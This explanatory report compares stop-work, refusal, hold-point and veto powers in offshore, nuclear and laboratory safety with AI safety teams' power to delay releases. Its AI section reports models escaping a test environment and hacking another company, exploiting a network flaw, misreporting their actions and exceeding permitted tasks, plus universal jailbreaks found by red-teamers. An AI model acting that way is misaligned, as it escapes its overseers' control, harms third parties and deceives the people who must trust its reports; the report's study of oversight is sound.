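# Stop-work authority of safety staff in laboratories and industry, compared with AI safety teams' power to delay releases

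## What it means to be able to stop work

Stop-work authority is the power to halt work immediately, without waiting for a manager to agree. Employers in dangerous industries such as offshore drilling and nuclear energy grant it, sometimes to named safety staff and sometimes to everyone on the site. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, also employ safety staff, who test new models for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. These staff mostly report what they find, and executives or a board committee decide whether to release the model.

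How much AI safety teams differ from safety staff in laboratories and industry depends on what "able to stop work" means, and people use the phrase loosely. A rigger who can halt a crane, a welder who can refuse to work under it and an inspector who must sign off before its first lift all have some power over the job. But they would differ considerably in how well they could resist pressure from a manager in a hurry.

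### Five powers that look alike

Stop-work authority is the power to make other people stop work immediately, with any disagreement discussed afterwards. A technician who smells gas has this authority if everyone on the floor must stop when the technician tells them to, without waiting for a supervisor.

The right to refuse is narrower, because it protects a worker who personally declines a dangerous task but gives no power over anyone else. An electrician may stay out of a flooded basement while the employer looks for another electrician. In the United States, *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, from the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), lists four conditions. The worker must have asked the employer to remove the danger, where possible, and must genuinely believe that the danger is imminent. A reasonable person would have to agree that there is a danger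 of death or serious injury, and there must be too little time to get the hazard corrected through ordinary channels, such as an inspection. OSHA's guidance on retaliation adds that the worker must have had no reasonable, safe alternative assignment. OSHA also tells workers to stay at the worksite until the employer orders them to leave, which suggests that the right affects little beyond the one task.

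Contractors' staff at US Department of Energy sites can both decline a task and stop work, which the Code of Federal Regulations lists as separate rights. Workers may decline a task only if they reasonably believe that it threatens them with death or serious physical harm and that normal reporting would take too long. They may stop work when any employee is exposed to "imminently dangerous conditions or other serious hazards", but they must do so responsibly and follow the site's approved procedures. The Department of Energy's poster for these workplaces, *Job safety and health* (2024), also lists the two rights separately.

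A hold point is a stage that work may not pass until a named person or body has approved it. For example, builders may have to wait for an engineer to check the steel inside the formwork before they pour concrete. Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, part of an Australian builder's quality manual, contrasts this with a witness point, where the inspector may attend but work may continue regardless. A hold point applies even if nobody suspects a danger. UKNNL (2026), the British nuclear laboratory, lets its representative add hold points to a contractor's quality plan, and the contractor may not go past them without the laboratory's verification or permission.

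Under stop-work authority, work continues until somebody speaks up, whereas at a hold point it waits until somebody signs. Silence should therefore be safe at a hold point, provided that everyone remembers it and knows what counts as releasing it. Jefferson Lab (2015), a US physics laboratory, relayed two cases where that failed. In one, staff assumed that a discussion of a fume hood among the responsible people amounted to approval, since nobody had objected to the decontamination gel they meant to use. Contamination spread, and the review and corrective work disrupted operations for weeks. In the other, the people involved had understood the hold point, but nobody remembered the trigger value when it mattered, and they finished the job without pausing.

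A veto, or approval right, is the power to block work or a release by refusing approval. It belongs to a person or body, whereas a hold point is a place in the schedule. A clerk who must stamp a form once every box is ticked keeps a hold point but has no veto, unlike an engineer who can reject the completed form. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, can have both over new plant, because condition 19 of a nuclear site licence lets it require the operator to get its consent before moving from one stage of construction to the next.

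Someone in an advisory role has a duty to assess and recommend, but someone else decides and may reject the recommendation. A ringside doctor has an advisory role if he can tell the promoter that a boxer is unfit but can't stop the fight. Writers on AI often use the language of advice without remarking on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), for instance, says that the results of risk evaluation "inform" product-release decisions, which implies that someone other than the evaluators makes them.

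### Questions to ask of any such power

Stop-work authority can be assessed by asking who holds the power, on what grounds they may use it, whether the halt takes effect before anyone else agrees, who may restart the work, and what protects the person who used it. Job titles and policy names are less useful, since a company can call almost anything stop-work authority.

The holder of stop-work authority may be every worker, one officer, a committee or an outside regulator. The number of holders matters as well as their rank, because a power that everyone on site holds does not depend on one officer being there. The grounds for stopping work determine what the holder must be sure of, and how sure. OSHA's reasonable-person test requires a real danger of death or serious injury, while at a hold point a missing signature is enough. Grounds written for bodily injury would fit an AI model rather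 badly, because a model that gives a false account of its own actions does not put anyone in the office in immediate physical danger.

Stop-work authority differs from nearly all similar powers in when the work stops. If the halt has to wait for a manager's agreement, the person calling for it has only an advisory role.

Restart authority, the power to decide that halted work may resume, probably deserves more attention than it gets. If the manager whose schedule suffered can order everyone back to work ten minutes later, the halt has only delayed the work by ten minutes. On US offshore platforms, anyone may stop imminently dangerous work, but under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, only the person with final authority over the facility may restart it. In Britain, the decision to start up a reactor belongs to an outside regulator, the Office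 for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR gave its last consent to start up Reactor 4 at the Hinkley Point B power station on 25 May 2018. The station's maintenance schedule required a shutdown three years after that consent, so the operator, EDF, had to ask for ONR's agreement to run the reactor one year longer.

The Department of Energy rule grants its rights "without reprisal", and workers whose employer punishes them for refusing work have 30 days to complain to OSHA. Because this remedy comes only after the punishment, a worker deciding whether to speak up has to trust that it will work.

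### One fault, an hour before the start

Suppose a chemistry laboratory plans to run a high-pressure reaction at ten o'clock. At nine, the safety officer sees that the vessel's relief valve, which should open if the pressure gets too high, has corroded and may be stuck. Two technicians are already loading the vessel. The principal investigator, who leads the project and is responsible for its laboratory, expects a visitor from the funding body at half past nine and thinks the valve will work.

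With stop-work authority, the officer tells the technicians to stop, and they have stopped by 9:01. The principal investigator hears about it afterwards. The officer may be wrong, and the morning may be wasted over a valve that is only stained. How long the work stays stopped depends largely on who has the authority to restart it. If the principal investigator has it, a quick look at the valve could put the technicians back to work by 9:15. If a second engineer has to approve the valve first, the reaction will probably have to wait for a new valve.

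If the laboratory offers only the right to refuse, the officer has almost no power to stop the reaction, because the officer was never going to stand next to the vessel and so has no task to decline. The technicians can refuse. Suppose one of them asks for a new valve, is turned down, and declines to go on. An hour is too short for an inspection, so that part of the American test is easy to meet, but it may be harder to show that a reasonable person would see a real danger in a valve that nobody has tested. Even if the refusal is protected, the other technician is willing to do the work, so the reaction still starts at ten.

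A hold point is a stage that work may not pass without approval. In a laboratory, for example, technicians may load a vessel but not pressurise it until the safety officer has signed for the relief valve. Without that signature, the vessel stays at ordinary pressure, and the officer doesn't have to confront anyone. But if the officer signs on Monday and notices corrosion on Thursday, the hold point can no longer stop the work, which has already passed that stage.

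If the officer also has a veto, they can refuse to sign because the valve is corroded, even if the principal investigator produces a test certificate for it that is still in date. The reaction then cannot go ahead unless the rules allow an appeal to someone higher up. Without a veto, the officer would have to sign because the paperwork is complete.

In an advisory role, the officer writes to the principal investigator at 9:05 and recommends a postponement. Many principal investigators would agree, but this one thinks of the visitor and goes ahead. The vessel comes up to pressure on schedule, and the officer's warning stays on file, where it will be important to accident investigators if the valve fails.

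Whichever arrangement applied, the officer still has to work with the principal investigator the following week. If the officer stopped the reaction and the valve turned out to be sound, we can predict how that week will go only if we know whether the officer is protected from retaliation.

### What there is to stop at an AI company

The laboratory had one reaction to stop, while an AI company has three activities that someone might want to halt, and halting one can leave the others running.

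One is a training or test run. In a training run, computers adjust the many numbers inside a model, its weights, until it performs well. In a test run the model attempts tasks while staff or software record what it does. Both are work in progress in the plainest sense, so stop-work authority would suit them, and both can do harm before any customer has seen the model. An OpenAI system broke out of a secured test environment and hacked into computers at Hugging Face, another AI company, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) in The Korea Times. Halting a training run has a limit that halting a chemical reaction mostly lacks. As METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out, thieves can steal the weights of a trained model even if the company never trains it further. (METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.)

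Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff, before or without public release. Apollo Research (2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, instead count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. Under their definition, internal deployment can continue long after release.

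*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often run their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. Outsiders seldom see this stage, but Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave evaluators access to their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal obligations begin mainly when a company releases a system. However, California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to submit quarterly summaries.

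Public release, when customers get access to the model through an app or a paid service, is the obvious place for a hold point. Before release, staff run several kinds of tests. They use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to measure how well the model writes code or does research. They check for dangerous capabilities, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. They also test for misalignment, meaning behaviour at odds with what developers and users intend. For this they may compare the model's account of a task with the record of what it did, or check whether it behaves differently once it recognises a test. Finally, they attack their own safeguards, trying to get the model to do things it would normally refuse or to evade the software that monitors it.

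Some companies invite outsiders, known as red-teamers, to make the same attacks. Charnock and colleagues report that government red-teamers in Britain and the United States tested non-public versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards and found universal jailbreaks, techniques that get round a model's protections across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen those safeguards.

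A test result stops work only if someone with the authority to stop it acts on the result. That authority may lie well above the testers. At OpenAI, an internal group makes recommendations, the leadership decides, and a board committee can delay a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October launch of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that internal tests had found that the model did not always disclose its actions accurately and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the press. This is consistent with Jain having a veto, but also with Jain having given advice that the leadership took.

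A company that holds back a release can still run the model internally unless someone separately decides to shut it down. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI will keep using GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later GPT-6 models. It also plans to investigate what went wrong, which would be hard without running the model. Jain said in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* that development should be safe inside the company too, but added that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". This suggests that a model can fall short of the standard for release and still be considered good enough for internal use.

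In its other halt that month, OpenAI suspended training of its most powerful models after one of them (not GPT-6.1 Astra) exploited a flaw in network settings and got answers from an outside chatbot. The Korea Times reported that training will resume when the company is confident it has fixed the problem. OpenAI itself decides when to restart, whereas Hinkley Point B needed a regulator's approval.

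Several kinds of evidence bear on who can stop work, and each has limits. Written rules are the best guide to who holds the power and on what grounds, but they reveal almost nothing about whether anyone dares to use it. Accident investigations reconstruct, sometimes minute by minute, who saw the danger and who kept quiet, but successful stoppages seldom lead to investigations, so failures are overrepresented. Surveys and experiments can estimate how often people stop unsafe work, though what people report on a questionnaire often differs from what they do on a shift. AI companies' own disclosures are first-hand evidence of pauses and delays, but the companies choose which ones to disclose. Press reports cover cases that a company would rather keep private, but often rely on sources whom readers cannot identify. Former staff can describe how a recommendation was received, though they may know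 only their own part of the company and may have left because they lost the argument. Of these sources, only theoretical argument addresses whether AI safety staff should have stop-work authority, but it cannot establish what happens in practice.

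## Stop-work rules in energy and industry

Anyone working on an oil or gas platform in US federal waters, including contractors, may stop a job that threatens serious harm, and the people doing the job must obey. Workers at US Department of Energy sites have a similar power, but on vaguer terms. Federal regulations protect quality inspectors at nuclear plants from commercial pressure, but the clause protecting them doesn't mention stopping work. Most other American workers have only the right to refuse a task themselves.

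### Offshore platforms

The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), the Department of the Interior's offshore safety regulator, requires every operator to run a safety and environmental management system. The Code of Federal Regulations lists 17 elements that each system must have, including stop-work authority.

Under section 250.1930, operators must give all personnel "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal, to stop work" when an imminent risk exists. Personnel, who include contractors as well as the operator's own employees, may also decline a task on the same grounds. A safety officer and a crane operator on the platform therefore have the same authority to halt a job. Because stopping dangerous work is also a responsibility, a worker who sees the danger and says nothing has arguably failed to do part of the job.

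BSEE defines imminent risk or danger as any workplace condition, activity or practice that "could reasonably be expected to cause" death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. The environmental part covers land, air, mineral deposits and the marine, coastal or human environment. A worker could therefore stop a fuel transfer because a hose looks ready to split over the sea, even if nobody on board would be hurt. The worker only has to show that a reasonable person could expect the hose to split.

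Anyone who is told to stop must do so immediately. The person in charge of the job must then make sure the work stops in an orderly and safe way, because a crew that walked off with a load hanging from the crane would create a new danger. BSEE explained in the Federal Register (2013), the government journal where it published the rule, that stop-work authority is limited to the specific task or activity that poses the risk, so halting a lift does not shut down the platform.

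Work may resume when the one person with ultimate work authority determines that the imminent risk "does not exist or no longer exists". The decision must be put in writing as soon as practicable. Under section 250.1931, this person makes the final decisions about activities and operations on the facility. The operator chooses the person or position, and everyone on board must know who it is at all times. If a drilling rig is working over a fixed platform, one person must hold the authority over both.

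That wording gives the holder considerable discretion. The holder can conclude that the worker was mistaken without agreement from the worker or a safety officer, and the written record may come after work has restarted. The operator, which chose the holder, loses money while the job is stopped. However, the rule takes the decision away from the supervisor of the halted task, who may be under the most immediate pressure to finish it.

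The words "without fear of reprisal" are the worker's main protection. If an operator's system falls short, BSEE can issue a notice of noncompliance, impose civil penalties or begin proceedings to disqualify the company from operating offshore. These measures against the operator may deter it from punishing people who stop work, but the regulations on management systems give a worker who has already lost a job no procedure for getting it back.

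### What the industry objected to

BSEE's predecessor had for years encouraged operators to adopt an industry standard for safety management voluntarily. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, it made safety management systems compulsory, and in September 2011 it proposed adding stop-work authority to them. BSEE issued the final rule in April 2013 and gave operators until June 2014 to comply with most of it. The agency wanted management systems to reduce human error and organisational failure, and it argued that everyone offshore should share responsibility for stopping dangerous work.

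The agency received 35 sets of comments on the whole proposal, from companies, trade associations, environmental groups and individuals. Some commenters wanted stop-work programmes to stay voluntary. They pointed out that in past offshore accidents the programmes had not worked as designed, because people feared reprisal and hesitated to use them. This is a weak reason to keep the programmes voluntary, but it raises a real difficulty, because workers may still fear reprisal after the power becomes law. BSEE replied that a mandatory programme was necessary to promote safety and to make sure that all personnel knew their responsibility. That reply addresses workers who didn't know they could stop a job better than it addresses those who knew but were afraid.

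Other commenters thought the grounds for stopping work were too broad. They argued that most offshore operations involve some danger, which crews manage with barriers and controls, so the power should apply only to unusual danger. They proposed limiting it to risks that are "imminent and significant". BSEE declined because it is difficult to quantify when a risk becomes significant. This seems right, since a worker beside a leaking valve is in a poor position to do that calculation. But BSEE also replied that operators have flexibility to decide which activities and risks their stop-work programmes need to address. An operator who wanted a narrower power could try to use that flexibility to get it, although the definition of imminent risk would still bind the company.

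BSEE left the decision to restart work with the holder of ultimate work authority, who is responsible for safety and operations across the whole facility. One commenter had argued that the task's immediate supervisor would sometimes be a better judge, and the supervisor probably does know the task better. BSEE also refused to let the holder be elsewhere when a crew visits a normally unmanned platform, so the operator has to put someone with that authority on site.

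BSEE estimated that the 2013 rule as a whole, including new requirements for audits and job safety analyses, would cost the industry about $17 million a year. It found the benefits hard to quantify, and compared the cost with that of single accidents, such as a 1987 underground blowout that tilted a platform in the Gulf of Mexico and cost $274 million. The rule would pay for itself if it prevented one such accident every 16 years, but the comparison does not show whether it would.

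BSEE wrote the two stop-work sections in 2013 and has not changed them since, even when the June 2026 amendments brought newer industry standards into the offshore regulations (NIST, 2026). BSEE also plans to revise the management-system rules by adopting a newer edition of the industry standard, covering cybersecurity and updating the auditing requirements, but its description of the plan in the *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) does not mention stop-work authority.

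### Department of Energy sites

Contractors do much of the work at the Department of Energy's laboratories and nuclear sites. *Worker Safety and Health Program*, Part 851 of the federal regulations (eCFR), gives all their workers the power to stop work, which workers on offshore platforms also have. It also requires contractors to use qualified safety staff to direct and manage the safety programme, but gives those staff no separate power to halt a job.

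The grounds for stopping work are less clear, because Part 851 describes them twice and the descriptions differ. Under the paragraph on management's duties, contractors must set up procedures that let workers stop work if they reasonably believe that a task poses an imminent risk of death, serious physical harm or another serious hazard. The workers must also believe that there is too little time for normal hazard reporting. Under the list of workers' rights, they may stop work for imminent danger or "other serious hazards", with no condition about time.

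Suppose a technician finds that colleagues are breathing solvent vapour at a level that could damage their livers over several months. The list of rights gives the technician a good case for stopping the work, since the hazard is serious even if it is slow. A manager could cite the paragraph on procedures and reply that there was time to file a report. The site's procedures would probably determine the outcome, because workers must follow them when they stop work.

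The technician may never have read either paragraph. Contractors must display a poster about workers' rights, and the Department of Energy's version mentions stopping work only in "imminently dangerous conditions". Anyone who relied on the poster would think the vapour did not justify stopping work.

The rule covers fewer kinds of harm than its offshore counterpart. It concerns hazards to employees, so a leak that threatened only a nearby river would not justify stopping work. Part 851 also does not apply to radiological hazards or nuclear explosives operations to the extent that other federal regulations govern them.

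Part 851 does not say who decides when work may restart. The contractor can specify this in its written safety programme, which the head of the department's local office must approve. If the office neither approves nor rejects the programme within 90 days, it counts as approved, so the contractor's restart arrangements can take effect without anyone at the department agreeing to them.

The Secretary of Energy has a much stronger power. The Secretary can order a contractor to stop work over a situation that violates the rule, potentially violates it or is otherwise inconsistent with it, even if no one is in imminent danger. The order takes effect immediately unless it sets another date. The contractor has 15 days to ask the Secretary to withdraw or change the order, but asking does not suspend it. The Secretary can therefore stop work on weaker grounds than anyone closer to the work, presumably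 because a Secretary has lawyers and time to investigate, and is unlikely to use the power often.

A contractor that breaks the rule, for instance by punishing a worker who stopped a job, can lose money. Contractors that the government indemnifies against nuclear accidents face civil penalties of up to $121,876 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. The department can reduce its payments to other contractors.

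### Quality staff at nuclear plants

Quality-assurance staff at a nuclear plant check that safety equipment meets its specifications and that people have done safety-related work correctly. Criterion I of Appendix B, part of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations, requires that these staff have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, to "initiate, recommend, or provide solutions", and to verify that the solutions are carried out (text republished by CustomsMobile). They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Slides on the NRC's website present this passage under the heading of independence (NRC, 2009).

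These staff can act on much weaker grounds than offshore workers can. An inspector can raise a missing weld record as a quality problem even if the weld is perfect and nobody is in danger. But the passage does not expressly give the inspector power to halt the welding. The inspector's role of identifying problems and recommending solutions is advisory, though it is well protected because the inspector does not report to a manager under schedule pressure.

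The industry standard NQA-1 adds something closer to a hold point. In the text reproduced by EFCOG, an association of Department of Energy contractors, quality staff also have the authority to make sure that further processing, delivery, installation or use of a defective item "is controlled until proper disposition" of the defect. If an inspector finds a crack in a pump casing, the pump should not be installed until someone has decided whether to repair it, scrap it or accept it as it is, but other work can continue. The standard also gives quality staff direct access to managers senior enough to take appropriate action, which suggests that it is up to those managers to stop anything beyond the defective item.

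Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the NRC proposed a new appendix of streamlined quality requirements, which nuclear companies could choose instead of Appendix B. The new criteria would let companies match the strictness of quality assurance to the equipment concerned, and the NRC would stop overseeing suppliers in some cases. If a company chose the new appendix, the independence of its quality staff would depend on that appendix and on the company's own arrangements.

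### The right to refuse

Outside such specially regulated workplaces, American occupational safety law gives workers a much weaker right to stop work. Under 29 CFR 1977.12, employees generally have no right to walk off the job because conditions might be unsafe. They may refuse work that poses a real danger of death or serious injury, but only under the conditions OSHA lists.

The Supreme Court reviewed that exception in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). At a Whirlpool appliance factory in Ohio, maintenance workers had to step onto a wire-mesh screen that hung about 20 feet above the floor to catch objects falling from an overhead conveyor. In June 1974, one worker fell through it and died. Twelve days later, a foreman ordered two others onto the screen, and they refused because they thought it was still unsafe. The company sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift and gave them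 written reprimands. Whirlpool argued that the Secretary of Labor had no authority to create a right to refuse, because Congress had not put one in the statute. The Court unanimously upheld the regulation.

In reaching that result, the Court emphasised how little power the regulation gave. The two men could refuse to go onto the screen, but they could not keep anyone else off it or order Whirlpool to repair it. They also risked being disciplined if a court later found their refusal unreasonable or in bad faith. On an offshore platform, the same men could have ordered everyone off the screen, and it would have stayed empty until the person with ultimate work authority was satisfied that it was safe.

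Even OSHA's inspectors can't close a dangerous factory on their own authority. If the employer won't remove an imminent danger, the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court for an order. Congress required this because it was wary of letting officials shut down private businesses without a judge's approval. The Supreme Court found that workers' right to refuse dangerous work did not conflict with that choice, partly because the right is limited.

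### Easy to stop, harder to restart

Offshore, a single worker with a reasonable fear can stop a job by speaking up, but before it restarts, a particular person must determine that the danger is absent, and the decision must be recorded in writing. This imbalance makes sense if a mistaken stop usually wastes some hours of work and a mistaken restart could kill people. Under NQA-1, quality staff can similarly hold back a single component by finding a defect, which someone must resolve before the component can move on. Part 851 makes stopping fairly easy but lets each site decide how work restarts. For a worker with only the right to refuse, the balance is the wrong way round, because refusing requires strong grounds and the employer can carry on at once with somebody else.

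The main limit on workers' power to stop a job is the word "imminent". Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement procedures could remove it. BSEE's definition doesn't mention time. Read literally, it could cover a corroded pipe that will probably burst next winter. But a worker on deck is unlikely to parse the definition, and BSEE's own explanation of the rule also refers to an "immediate" risk. Most people would probably take "imminent" in its ordinary sense and leave the pipe to the maintenance department rather than stop work.

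For dangers that develop slowly, the offshore regulations rely more on hold points. If equipment is outside the manufacturer's recommended limits, the operator must correct it before using it again. The person in charge of the facility must sign a safety analysis before a job begins, and a new or significantly modified facility must go through a safety review before it starts up. These measures work well for hazards that someone has already anticipated, but they are less useful when a worker only suspects a problem, such as when an unfamiliar vibration may or may not mean a failing bearing.

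If an AI company copied the offshore rule word for word, managers could easily dispute its testers' power to stop work, because many of the dangers testers find are slow or uncertain. The grounds on which quality staff at nuclear plants can act would fit better, because a failure to meet the specification is enough, but the company would have to add the power to stop work.

### What operators have to write down

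The offshore rules produce little evidence of whether workers use their power to stop a job. Operators must keep records of stop-work training for two years, but the record-keeping section does not require them to count stoppages or note who called them. The written decisions to restart work come closest to a count, but a platform may have none on file either because it had a safe year or because its workers were afraid to stop work.

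Inspections and audits help somewhat. An accredited outside auditor must lead an audit of each operator's system every three years, and BSEE may visit to check whether personnel are following it. An auditor can establish that a welder attended the training and knows who holds ultimate work authority, but it is much harder to find out whether the welder would interrupt a senior driller.

One commenter on the 2013 rule suggested requiring operators to commission an independent, anonymous survey at least once every three years, partly to learn whether stopping work had become a normal part of how people operated. BSEE wrote in the Federal Register that it saw value in the idea but left it for future guidance or rulemaking. In August 2026, the regulations on management systems still did not require such a survey.

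## Stop-work rules in research laboratories

In American research laboratories, a safety officer's power to stop work depends largely on the hazard. Hospitals and other organizations that use radioactive material on patients must give their radiation safety officer the authority to stop unsafe operations. Universities that work with the most dangerous engineered viruses must appoint a biosafety officer, but that officer's only duties under the main federal rules are to inspect, report and advise. Committees that oversee animal research can suspend a project, but only by a vote at a meeting. Unlike the offshore rule, which lets everyone on a platform halt a job, none of these rules gives that power to everyone in the building.

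### The biosafety officer

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, publishes the main American rules for experiments with engineered genetic material, the *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*. These molecules are DNA or RNA that researchers have spliced together or made artificially. The University of Alabama tells its researchers that an institution that takes any NIH money for such research must follow the guidelines in all such research, including projects the NIH does not fund.

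NIH requires an institution to appoint a biosafety officer only for three kinds of research: work at biosafety levels 3 and 4 (the two strictest of four containment levels), work on a scale of more than 10 litres, and work on organisms with gene drives, which are genetic elements that offspring inherit more often than they would by chance.

Section IV-B-3 of the NIH Guidelines lists the duties of the biological safety officer. The officer carries out "periodic inspections to ensure that laboratory standards are rigorously followed", reports significant problems, violations and accidents to the institution and its biosafety committee, draws up emergency plans for spills, and investigates accidents. The officer also advises on laboratory security and gives technical advice on safety procedures. The list does not include a power to halt work.

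Neither the word "ensure" nor NIH's statement that the duties "include, but are not limited to" those listed gives an officer a strong argument for having the power to stop work. "Ensure" describes the purpose of the inspections, and NIH makes the principal investigator responsible for correcting dangerous conditions. The open-ended list lets an institution add a power to stop work but doesn't itself grant one.

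Suppose a biosafety officer finds a researcher in a level 3 laboratory handling a virus in a safety cabinet whose airflow has failed. The officer can warn that this is dangerous, and most researchers would probably stop. If this one wants to finish the last few samples, the officer can call the principal investigator and report a violation to the committee, but the Guidelines don't require the researcher to stop on the officer's order. The officer is in much the same position as an AI company's safety testers.

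### The biosafety committee and the principal investigator

The institutional biosafety committee has much more power than the officer, but most of it applies before an experiment begins. The committee has at least five members, two of whom must have no other connection with the institution. It assesses a project's facilities, staff training and required containment, and approves projects that conform with the Guidelines. For many experiments, the principal investigator may not start or change the research until the committee has approved it, which gives the committee both a hold point and a veto. Members may not review projects in which they take part or have a financial interest.

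Once work is under way, the committee's powers are less clear. It must review research periodically for compliance and report significant problems or violations to NIH within 30 days, but the NIH Guidelines do not expressly let it suspend a project it has approved. A committee could reasonably argue that its power to approve research includes the power to withdraw approval, especially since the institution must ensure that all its research complies. An investigator could dispute this.

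The gap is widest for a category of low-risk experiments, including many with harmless bacteria, that researchers may begin as soon as they notify the committee. The committee must still review and approve the proposal, but it may do so after the experiment has started. If it rejects the proposal, the work must stop, but Section IV-B-2, which sets out the committee's functions, provides no procedure for stopping it. The low risk makes this less worrying, though the committee may be reviewing the proposal to check that the researcher has classified the risk correctly.

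The principal investigator has day-to-day control and must supervise the staff's safety performance, keep the physical containment intact and "correct work errors and conditions" that could release engineered material. Of the three, only the investigator clearly has the authority to tell the researcher at the broken cabinet to stop. The investigator can also let the researcher continue ten minutes later, because the Guidelines don't require anyone else to agree before approved work resumes.

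NIH seems to have chosen this arrangement deliberately. It opens the chapter on responsibilities by acknowledging that the Guidelines cannot cover every situation and that "motivation and good judgment" are essential to protecting health and the environment. When people disagree about whether an experiment should continue, the Guidelines leave the decision with the investigator, who usually knows the experiment best but also has the most reason to continue, because they want the results.

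### Radiation safety officers

The NRC, the nuclear regulator that protects the independence of quality staff at power plants, has a different rule for the medical use of radioactive material. Section 35.24 of its regulations, *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program*, requires a hospital or other licensee to give its radiation safety officer "sufficient authority, organizational freedom, time, resources, and management prerogative" to identify safety problems, "initiate, recommend, or provide corrective actions", "stop unsafe operations", and verify that people carry out the corrections.

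Apart from the power to stop work, the list closely matches the functions of quality staff at nuclear plants. The NRC needed only three words to give a well-protected adviser that power. This is a good reason not to read a similar power into the biosafety officer's duties, since a federal agency can easily write it down when it wants an officer to have it.

The grounds are also broad, because "unsafe" doesn't require imminent danger or a risk of death or serious injury. Suppose an officer learns that the instrument a clinic uses to measure radioactive doses failed its check that morning, and staff are preparing injections anyway. The patients might get somewhat too much or too little radiation, and probably none would be in danger that day. A worker with only OSHA's right to refuse work would have a weak case, but the officer could reasonably call the operation unsafe and stop it.

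The power to stop work belongs to the radiation safety officer alone, who doesn't need a vote from the radiation safety committee that larger programmes must set up. Management must put the officer's authority in writing, so the officer should have a document to show if a physician questions the right to close a treatment room. The officer must also accept responsibility for the programme in writing. An associate officer can take on some of the duties but not the authority, so an associate who finds something unsafe may have to call the officer before anyone is required to stop. When the officer is away, the licensee can appoint a qualified temporary replacement for up to 60 days a year.

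Section 35.24 does not specify who may restart the work. The officer has some influence because the officer must verify corrections, and a manager who resumed treatment before that check would be ignoring part of the rule. But a hospital could still let somebody else decide when patients may return. The section also does not protect an officer from reprisal if a decision to stop work turns out to be mistaken.

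The NRC's wording is even more direct for companies that use radiation to inspect welds and castings for hidden flaws. FindLaw's *Radiation Safety Officer for industrial radiography* lists among the officer's duties "to assume control for instituting corrective actions including stopping of operations when necessary", which makes it hard for a company to describe the officer as only an adviser.

### The responsible official for dangerous pathogens

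A separate set of federal rules covers select agents, which are pathogens and toxins, such as the anthrax bacterium, that could seriously threaten public health. A laboratory that holds them must name a responsible official. The government approves this person only after the Attorney General conducts a security risk assessment. Under section 73.9 of the public health regulations (as published on FindLaw), the official must "have authority and responsibility to act on behalf of the entity" and must "ensure compliance" with the rules. The official must also be physically present, not just available by telephone.

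These words don't mention stopping work, but they probably allow it. A university can halt an experiment in its own building, so someone with authority to act for the university should be able to do the same. That authority could also cover other actions, such as locking a freezer or sending staff home. Its weakness is that the official acts for the institution. If the university's president wanted the work to continue, the official might have to show that continuing would break the select agent rules, and a practice can be dangerous without breaking them.

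The biosafety officer and the responsible official can be the same person. That person could plausibly order an immediate halt to work in the anthrax laboratory but only advise a colleague who was working carelessly with an engineered virus that is not on the select agent list.

### The animal-research committee

Committees that oversee animal research are expressly allowed to suspend it, a power that NIH does not give to biosafety committees. Under section 2.31 of the federal animal-welfare regulations, the committee "may suspend an activity that it previously approved" if researchers depart from the principal investigator's description as the committee approved it. The committee does not need proof that an animal is suffering.

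However, suspending an activity is slow because the committee must first review the matter at a meeting with a quorum, and a majority of that quorum must vote for suspension. If a member sees an unapproved operation under way on Tuesday and the committee can't meet until Thursday, the regulation doesn't let that member suspend the project alone in the meantime. The power therefore resembles a veto that the committee can still use after the work has begun, rather than stop-work authority.

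After a suspension, a senior manager known as the institutional official must review the reasons with the committee and take corrective action. The official must then report that action, with a full explanation, to the Department of Agriculture and to any federal agency that funds the project. This reporting duty probably makes institutions less likely to restart the work quickly and quietly. The section doesn't specify who can end the suspension. The neighbouring section, 2.32, forbids reprisals against staff and committee members who report violations.

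The table applies the five questions about stopping work to each of these officers and committees.

| Who holds the power | Grounds | Does the halt take effect at once? | Who may restart the work | Protection from reprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety officer | None, because the NIH Guidelines give no power to halt work | No | Question does not arise | None stated |
| Biosafety committee | Research does not conform with the NIH Guidelines | It can block a start or a change, but has no express power over approved work | The committee, by giving approval | None stated |
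| Radiation safety officer (medical use) | "Unsafe operations" | Yes | Not stated | None in section 35.24 |
| Responsible official (select agents) | Implied by the duty to ensure compliance | Probably | Not stated | None stated |
| Animal-research committee | Work departs from the approved description | No, it needs a majority vote at a meeting | Not stated, but the institutional official takes corrective action | For people who report violations |

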